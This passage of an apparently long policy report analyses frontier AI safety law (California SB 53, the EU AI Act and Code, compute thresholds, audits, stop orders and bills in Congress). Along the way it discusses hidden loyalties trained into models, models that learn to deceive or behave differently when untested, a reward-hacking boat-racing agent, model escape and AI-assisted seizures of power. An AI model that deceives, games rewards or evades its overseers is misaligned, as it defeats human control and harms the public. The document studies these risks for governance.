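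A hidden loyalty is a tendency, deliberately trained into a model, to serve someone's interests while appearing neutral. If a ministry used such a model to sort its intelligence reports, the model might sort them accurately for years and then leave out one warning. Testing for hidden loyalties is at least as hard as testing for deception, because the person who planted the loyalty may know the tests. Letting independent investigators examine the training records would probably help more than asking the finished model more questions.

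Sharing access to the strongest models conflicts with the obligations for weapons and cyberattacks, which limit that access to a small group. A developer can avoid part of this conflict by sharing access with a few institutions that have different interests, such as a court, a legislature's research office and an outside safety institute, rather than with the public. That would add some risk of theft, since each additional institution is another place to break into.

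Current law supports whistleblower protection more than any other remedy, but California ties it largely to catastrophic risk. The digest of *SB 53* describes protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from such a risk. A coup directed by a company's own leaders would fit none of the pathways in the law's definition of catastrophic risk well, even if hundreds of people died, because the leaders would be supervising the model and it would be obeying its developer. A hidden loyalty planted by one rogue employee might fit better, because the model would be evading the company's control.

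*California SB 53* (2025) excludes lawful federal activity. That exclusion doesn't cover an unlawful seizure of power, but a government that wants more power will often change the law or claim that its actions are already legal. Even without this exclusion, a state could hardly police federal agencies through a disclosure law. Courts, legislatures and limits on government purchasing are more plausible checks, but they need to be in place before a seizure of power, because afterwards the new rulers would enforce the rules.

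### Losing influence without an incident

People can lose power without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Workers have received around 60% of US national income for over a century, and they spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and listen to them. If AI does most of the work, those reasons weaken. Oil-rich states that don't depend on taxing their citizens already show how this can happen.

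Kulveit and colleagues expect each system to weaken the others, though voting could continue throughout and each AI model may be doing exactly what its user asked. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A government might respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for money, and it would no longer need their taxes.

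A definition like California's, which requires a single incident, can't cover gradual change like this. If labour's share fell from 60% to 20% over 20 years, or two percentage points a year, no reporting deadline would ever start. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related scenario in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. California's definition might cover that event, but not the earlier disruptions that made it dangerous.

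Europe's open category doesn't require an incident, but under the Code each signatory assesses only whether the risks stemming from its own model are acceptable. Suppose ten developers sell similar models and one decides that its model may not replace human managers. If its customers move to the other nine, the developer loses business and the managers still lose their jobs. A rule for all ten still wouldn't cover developers in other countries, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that hold back could end up weaker than those that don't. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

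The whole account is also quite speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. A financial crash or an angry electorate could interrupt that progress. Each step is plausible, but nobody has shown how likely the process is to end in permanent disempowerment.

### Is this a job for frontier safety law?

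One could reply that general policy should address these harms. Tax law can redistribute income, competition law can limit the power of companies, and constitutional law can require a human judge. These laws apply to every employer and agency that uses AI, whichever model they choose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise places much of the work downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people's needs are met.

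The reply is mostly right about gradual disempowerment, since a frontier law that tried to protect wages and elections as well as prevent nerve gas attacks would probably do all three badly. It is less convincing about a seizure of power, because some of the necessary checks are inside the developer, and only a law that binds developers can require them. General policy also relies on governments. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments could become less responsive as gradual disempowerment proceeds, so waiting for clear evidence would be risky.

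Frontier AI law could at least help collect that evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. Developers have some of the relevant data because they can see how often customers let agents act without approval. A duty to publish annual totals, without naming customers, would cost little and would apply to all the large developers at once. It would not block any step in the pathway, but it would give legislators better evidence than anecdotes.

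## What brings an obligation into force

A law that puts a duty on large developers must define which developers are large. An obligation's trigger is the fact that brings it into force. Lawmakers can hardly use danger as the trigger, because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. They use a proxy instead, such as the amount of computing that went into a model, its developer's income, or a regulator's decision. Some duties also have their own triggers, such as a release, internal use, or one of the developer's own capability tiers, but these matter only once the law covers the developer.

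### Compute, revenue and designation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People often confuse it with computing speed. Europe sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the American state laws set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher. Compute is a proxy for general capability, because models trained with more of it have usually been able to do more.

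The two compute thresholds have different legal effects. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". Training with more than 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that it does, and a model below that threshold can still qualify if technical evaluations show such capabilities. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how dangerous it turns out to be.

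SB 53 also considers revenue, placing its heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a proxy for the ability to pay for those duties. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address objections to the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025).

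A company's models can become dangerous long before it earns much revenue. Under California's SB 53, a startup that had raised $5 billion, spent $1.5 billion a year on AI research and had nothing on sale would have to report critical safety incidents. When it released a frontier model, it would also have to publish basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It would not have to publish anything about how it assesses catastrophic risk. In the bill's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the Legislature accepts that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it may need to legislate again.

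Designation by a regulator is the most direct trigger. The European Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. SB 53 has no equivalent power. Designation could cover a small but dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. However, somebody has to notice the model and collect evidence about it first, and until then its developer can't be sure whether the rules apply.

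### Working out a model's training compute

Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, a computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust it. The usual estimate is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR in Digital Magazin's *Neu*. The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk because this is nearly four times its threshold of 10^25, but California doesn't count it as a frontier model because it is only 38% of the state's threshold of 10^26. A model of the same size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach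 10^26.

Outsiders can do this calculation only if they know both numbers. Developers of closed models have not officially published exact compute figures, so the available figures are estimates.

Even a developer with complete records has to decide which computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and that it is unclear whether the repeated work counts twice. They add that if a model keeps learning after release, running it might count as training. SB 53 includes the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the computing that a developer uses to generate training data with another model.

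This omission matters for distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. Suppose that a large model has 1 trillion parameters and took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. It writes 10 trillion tokens of text, at two operations per parameter per token, and the developer uses that text to train a model with 40 billion parameters. (These numbers are invented.)

| What counts towards the small model | Training compute | EU line (10^25) | American line (10^26) |
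|---|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Also the computing that wrote its training text | 2.2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Also the training of the large model | 2.2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

A recital of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation, so the second row is probably right for Europe. The text of California's SB 53 fits the first row best. The small model might have much of the large model's skill in chemistry or hacking, but the law would not treat it as a frontier model under either of those rows.

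### What the compute line misses

Training compute was a better guide to capability when developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released earlier the same year. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

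Giving a model more time to answer can also improve its results, and the extra computing this uses does not count as training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it replies, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at maths and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's training threshold of 10^26 operations.

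The Code partly allows for this. Signatories recognise that assessments should consider how much computing power will be available when people use the model, and they can schedule extra tests for when that amount rises. But these provisions apply only to models that the AI Act already covers.

The proxy suits some threats much better than others:

| Threat | How well training compute finds the dangerous models | What it can miss |
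|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Fairly well for general chatbots | Distilled models and specialised biological ones |
| Cyberattacks | Well for the most advanced skills | Small open models with hacking tools, or many agents working together |
| Loss of control | Fairly well, and before training ends | Smaller internal models that build or monitor others |
| Harm by agents that nobody told to do it | Poorly | Permissions and supervision |
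| Manipulation | Poorly | The speed of the replies and the size of the audience |
| A seizure of power | Only by pointing to the likely companies | Who controls the model |

Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself bring in specialised biological models, because the laws cover only general-purpose ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold for biological models, requiring reports on those trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recommends that the UK also treat the two separately, with a regulator for the most advanced AI and other defences against biological design tools.

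The July attack on Hugging Face is an example of what training compute can't measure. Its scale came from hundreds of agents working together during a test, and the computing that ran them was not part of training. A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked whether dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel were really less dangerous than a single large one.

A critique published by Tech Policy Press, *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, argues that small models in sensitive settings can do as much harm as large ones, or more. This is true of a faulty model that a hospital relies on, but it's mostly an argument for separate laws on how people use AI. Those laws don't help much with a model that learned to deceive during training, since users can rarely detect the problem, let alone correct it.

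Despite these gaps, the best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. SB 53 applies to anyone who has begun training a model and intends to cross the threshold, so some duties can start before anyone knows what the model can do. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would often come too late. It would also give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, because finding one would make them subject to the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who dislike compute thresholds, concede that nobody has devised a better proxy among the technical properties of models.

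### When a proxy comes apart from its purpose

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls the general problem "governance misspecification". Its article *The governance misspecification problem* says this occurs when a legal rule "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". The idea comes from AI research. OpenAI researchers once trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to finish the race. Instead, it learned to score more points by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

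A misspecified rule can cover too much or too little. Suppose a town bans vehicles from a park to keep out diesel fumes. The ban is overinclusive because it also excludes electric cars. If the aim were to stop loud music, the ban would be underinclusive because people could still carry speakers in by hand. Some mismatch is acceptable in exchange for a clear rule. A speed limit is much easier for drivers to follow and police to enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving below the limit is dangerous.

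Over time, a compute threshold becomes both overinclusive and underinclusive. Computing gets cheaper, so companies well behind the frontier can afford to exceed it. Training methods also improve, so developers can get the same abilities with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed fell by two-thirds every year (an invented rate), abilities that took 1.1 × 10^26 operations at first would take 3.7 × 10^25 after one year, 1.2 × 10^25 after two and 4 × 10^24 after three. A new model with those abilities would be below California's threshold after one year and Europe's after three.

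The United States made this mistake with export controls on supercomputers. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as one that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, so by the end of 2000 it had raised the threshold in six steps to 85,000 million, 436 times the original. By then, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The government still used the measure until 2006. Large groups of small AI agents could make a compute threshold ineffective in the same way.

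The institute's article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often and updating it quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) warns against treating a threshold as an end in itself and calls for a way to update it. But raising the threshold helps only with overinclusion. It would exempt models that are no longer advanced, but also more of the small models that are dangerous for other reasons.

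### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have a company's spending bring obligations into force. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They argue that an AI model's safety depends on what its developer keeps doing, much as a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than changes in training methods.

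The approach suits threats that come from a company's conduct, such as the theft of secrets and sabotage. A foreign government that steals a new training method can build its own powerful model without copying anyone's weights, but the security section of an SB 53 framework has to cover only unreleased model weights. Sabotage could come, for instance, from an employee who tampers with the systems meant to detect dangerous behaviour.

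Company-based rules also suit the risks of internal use. If a developer uses a model to trade on the financial markets, the danger depends partly on the developer's other software and staff. Two models can also be riskier together than apart, for example if one is a capable agent without dangerous biological knowledge and the other is a weak model that has it. A rule that applies to each model separately could fail to cover this risk. Under a company-based rule, a developer could report regularly on all the models it is training, storing or using, and nobody would have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

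A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law can already treat related companies as one, and SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue together.

The more serious objection is that a spending threshold misses small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, and admit that they have no "very good answer" for regulating such models. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They think strict controls on who may possess a model might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

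Modified open models are a particularly awkward case because the duties of the company modifying the model would not match the danger under either approach. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and spends $50,000 on training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The company is far below the $1 billion line. SB 53 probably doesn't cover it either. The modified model is still a frontier model, but the act defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the act's computing threshold, and this company has used almost none.

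SB 53 already uses both a compute threshold, which decides which companies it covers, and a revenue threshold, which decides how much they must do. It would work better if it treated a developer as large for passing either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold. A startup that spends $1.5 billion on research and has no sales would then count as large, and ordinary small businesses would have no new duties.

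### Five to fifteen providers

The Code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs explain that this assumption rests on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which is tied to the most advanced models. When the Act passed, a handful of models exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations. The chairs cite estimates that hundreds will exceed it within a few years.

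No authority appears to have published a reliable count for either threshold, and developers' secrecy makes one hard to compile. The best recent indications are for Europe. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the coming months. By October, the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has not named the companies, and some may have no model above 10^25.

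Neither figure disproves the chairs' assumption, because the chairs were counting providers, and 15 providers with six models each would have 90 models. But the number of providers matters for supervision. The chairs wanted the European AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, which would be almost seven per provider if there were 15 providers but fewer than two if there were 60. With 60, the office would have less time for the few companies whose models are most likely to cause a disaster.

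The chairs suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or add capability thresholds. They also suggested that it announce it will enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier. Raising the threshold and designating dangerous models below it seems the best combination, since each corrects an error that the other does not.

### Updating the lines

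The Commission can change the European threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In July 2025, it planned to brief member states on an update that September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

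Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* described an internal note that made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Those criteria would matter more if the threshold were raised, because the Commission would need grounds for designating models that fall below it. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and it does not appear to have adopted one since.

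The Commission has meanwhile begun to enforce the existing rules. Its powers to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent questions to the 30 or so companies later that month. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI wants the Commission to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. This would have much the same practical effect as a higher threshold, without new legislation. But a company the Commission chose to ignore would still have every duty in the Act, and couldn't be sure how long it would be left alone.

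California's threshold is harder to change. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition from 2027, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). Legislators replaced that power with the yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, which can only recommend changes. The department has to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can easily apply a compute threshold before training, but outsiders have difficulty verifying it.

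On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited public comments until 1 June 2026, and the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The Legislature would then have to pass a bill before the definition changed. By contrast, when Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit within American export limits, the US Commerce Department announced a new rule in October 2023 that took effect in less than a week.

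## Obligations that serve every threat: published frameworks, audits and stop orders

Some duties apply whatever the threat is. A law can require a developer to write down how it manages its largest risks, let outsiders check whether it does so, and stop when the danger becomes too great. A narrower safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, does nothing to stop an AI system from hacking a bank.

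Legislators like such duties partly because threats change faster than statutes. No model had completed The Last Ones, the AISI's simulated company network, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, but one had by the following April. A list of cyber safeguards suited to 2025 would have been out of date within months. Another reason is that developers know far more than legislators about what their models can do.

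In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act early may lock in the wrong rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They present SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use the results to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach, under the motto "trust but verify".

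According to the Carnegie report, several risks that had been hypothetical were documented in the law's first year. California must still decide basic questions, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive.

So far the state has relied more on trusting developers than on checking their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the Attorney General. The paper also quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

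### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

A large developer's framework under SB 53 must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents and supervises its own staff. It must also describe the company's approach to using outside assessors. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* slightly overstates this last requirement when it says that frameworks must "include independent assessments", because the statute requires only a description of the approach.

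The Code also requires signatories to justify their risk tiers and estimate when they expect a model to pass the highest tier any of their models has reached. The European AI Office receives the unredacted framework, whereas a Californian developer can remove trade secrets and security details from the version it publishes.

In both places the developer writes most of the threat model. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One chooses to focus on a lone novice, and finds that its model raises his chance of making a weapon from 1% to 1.2%. The other focuses on a team of trained biologists, and finds that its model raises their chance from 20% to 40%. (The numbers are invented.) The first company concludes that its model is below the threshold, and the second adds expensive safeguards. Both have complied with SB 53, provided they followed their own frameworks.

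Writing a framework can also become a clerical task. The research group METR publishes a template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), with example language and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. The template carries a warning that METR does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels, but a company could probably use most of it anyway.

### One threat in three frameworks

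The big companies' frameworks are broadly similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 of them and finds the same main parts, including capability thresholds, security for model weights and limits on deployment. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model needs extra safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI also start from similar threat models for biological weapons. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is close to OpenAI's "High" level, which covers models that can give novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. The frameworks differ more in what happens after a model reaches the threshold.

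The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* examined this part of both documents in November 2025. Anthropic's rules for such models required threat modelling, attacks by hired testers, monitoring and checks on trusted users, but described them as general outcomes and set no measurable procedures. OpenAI's framework gave only illustrative examples of safeguards.

OpenAI's practice was more concrete than its framework. It released GPT-5 under the High level with refusal training, real-time filters, action against individual accounts, and identifiers for the customers of businesses that built on the model. These are sensible defences against a novice, but SB 53 makes only the framework enforceable. If a framework mentions filters only as an example, the developer could probably switch them off without violating it.

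Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) still recommended that the company replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Quantitative thresholds would make the framework easier to enforce, but they would be hard to set well for biology because the results of the laboratory trial described earlier were consistent with both a large uplift and none.

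### A promise the company can rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The Future of Life Institute still wants Anthropic to reverse this "walk-back" and restore the credibility of its commitments.

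SB 53 does not prevent a company from weakening its framework. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that finds its new model has crossed a threshold could therefore delete the threshold, release the model the same day, and publish the revised framework and its justification 30 days later.

The duty still has some value. A company can't quietly break a promise while continuing to advertise it, and critics, customers and legislators can challenge the justification it publishes. The company's staff also have to keep the promise until somebody senior is willing to change it publicly.

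But the duty gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a more specific and useful one carries greater legal risk. A developer that promises to test its model every month breaks the law if it misses a month, but it could skip several if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". Since each violation can bring a penalty, a careful lawyer will advise the vaguer wording.

A minimum standard would reduce this problem. The main bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks and would require a review every year. It keeps the rule that a company can change its framework first and explain the change within 30 days. Requiring the explanation first for changes that weaken a framework would place little burden on responsible developers, and would stop a company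 from deleting a threshold on the day of a release.

### Auditing the promise or the danger

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The auditor will mainly check whether a developer has done what the law and its own framework require, rather than whether its safety measures work, so a developer with a poor framework can pass.

The FRONTIER Act would require both. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Because the bill requires both revenue and spending, the startup with billions to spend and nothing on sale would again be exempt. The verifier would report to the government and the company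 at the same time, at least every six months, and cover internal use as well as public releases.

However, its standard of adequacy is odd. The verifier must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $10 trillion would pass as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 2%. Few people would accept that chance from a nuclear power station, however cheap its electricity. The benefits would also go largely to the company and its customers, while the catastrophe could harm anyone.

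Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this kind of verification, says that the bill makes verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill does so mainly through licences, which the government must revoke in some cases when an approved model turns out to be unsafe. Victims of a catastrophe could hardly ever sue a verifier, because the bill protects verifiers from liability except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. A verifier that followed the rules can't be guilty of such misconduct. Firms might refuse the job without some protection, since one mistake could ruin a small firm, but this much protection makes losing a licence nearly the only penalty a careless verifier faces.

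The Code also requires outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception matters because there are few qualified evaluators. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

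What an auditor can establish also depends on the threat:

| Threat | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Whether tests took place and filters resist attack | Whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory |
| Cyberattacks | How the company vets customers and protects its weights | Whether a vetted customer is honest |
| Loss of control | Isolation, monitoring and who can shut a model down | How the model behaves when nobody is testing it |
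| Harm by agents that nobody told to do it | What staff did about earlier alerts | What agents do on customers' computers |
| Manipulation | How often the model makes false claims | Whether a campaign changed an election |
| A seizure of power | Who can use unrestricted models, and who approved it | Whether someone has planted a hidden loyalty |

Audits look strongest against harm by agents, because the evidence is often already in the company's records, as it was at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. But only about 46 days passed between the first warning and the attack, so one audit visit a year, on a random date, would have had a 13% chance of falling in that period, and two visits six months apart would have had a 25% chance. A verifier with continuous access to alerts would have been much more likely to see the warning before the attack.

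The limits on the outside investigators of that attack showed that auditors' access matters as much as the frequency of audits. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier see unredacted records and question staff, and would require its report to describe any material limits on its access. In Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which campaigns for compulsory audits, says that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Even full access to a model's reasoning may therefore be less useful in a few years.

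In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes internal and external auditors. Trump has encouraged "self-policing", and a company that dismissed an inconvenient auditor would not break any law.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may quickly see problems that an auditor would miss, so whistleblower protection suits threats that begin inside a developer, such as dangerous internal use or a plot by its leaders. It helps less against crimes by customers, which staff may never notice.

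SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on their reports. Contractors fall outside this group, and a network engineer who notices strange traffic may too. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but a dangerous decision at an AI company may well be legal.

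The Code covers more people. Signatories promise not to retaliate against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers of the company's policy every year.

The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. Members of the public, presumably including employees, could report an incident confidentially, but nothing in the bill would stop a company from sacking employees if it found out they had reported one. Anthropic's draft bill includes whistleblower protection, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI models*. California's protection would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because the Act overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and does not mention employees.

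### Who can stop a model now

Under the Code, a signatory must not proceed if it finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable, though it decides for itself what is acceptable. This is the only rule now in use that requires a developer to stop before anyone is hurt, and it applies to every systemic risk.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. So far it has questioned companies, but there is no public record of a fine or a restriction.

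California has no comparable power. Its Attorney General can seek penalties, but none under SB 53 has become public.

The only known stop in the United States came from export controls. Anthropic lost the ability to offer two of its models on 12 June 2026 and restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export controls limit what foreigners can obtain from American companies. They do not set a test for whether a model is too dangerous to use or specify which repairs would end the suspension.

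This case supports both sides of the argument about stop orders. It shows that a government can stop a leading model quickly without bringing down the industry. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* notes that the same administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A company in that position can reasonably wonder whether the next order will be about safety, and it might want a written standard and review by a judge.

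The White House has also asked leading developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release, under a framework it doesn't plan to publish. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy partly by arguing that there is little settled method to reveal yet. That may be true, but outsiders still can't tell what would count as failing the assessment.

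### The bills in Congress

| Proposal | When the government could stop a model | Who would decide | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (House) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary, with court review afterwards | In committee; one sponsor was rewriting it in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Anthropic circulated it in October |
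| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (Senate) | When the government considers a model unsafe; details unsettled | Federal courts would have a role | Senators were negotiating in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House) | Developers must keep a way to suspend or shut down systems | Not specified in published summaries | Introduced in July |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The Commerce secretary could first issue a provisional order, without warning if the danger left no time for it. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have another 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on new findings.

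A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the secretary decides on day 40, five days remain to issue a final order. If the secretary misses that deadline, they cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

The maximum civil penalty for ignoring an order is $10 million a day. A company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so a fine alone might not stop it. The bill also provides for injunctions and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, which executives would probably take more seriously.

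The bill also covers help with a "cyber weapon" if that help isn't publicly available, so it would probably cover the hospital attack described earlier, which California's definition probably leaves out.

Anthropic's draft is narrower. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that a judge would decide on the suspension. As reported, the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model for any reason, while the House bill bars them only from suspending one because of imminent catastrophic risk.

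The October draft also seems narrower than Anthropic's own June proposals. Those proposals covered a fourth danger, automated research that could speed up the other risks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Published accounts of the draft list only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape, so it would also leave out chemical and nuclear weapons.

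Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have considered a duty of care for AI developers. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the Commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test its products. The duty would apply long before a disaster was close. Reuters could not find out what "reasonable" would mean, and Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes the proposal as aimed at nuclear and biological threats. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have introduced a separate Democratic bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

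Much of the bargaining in Congress is over state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest they would be spared. Anthropic's draft would override similar state rules. OpenAI also wants a federal law built on what the three states' laws have in common, which its *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* calls "reverse federalism".

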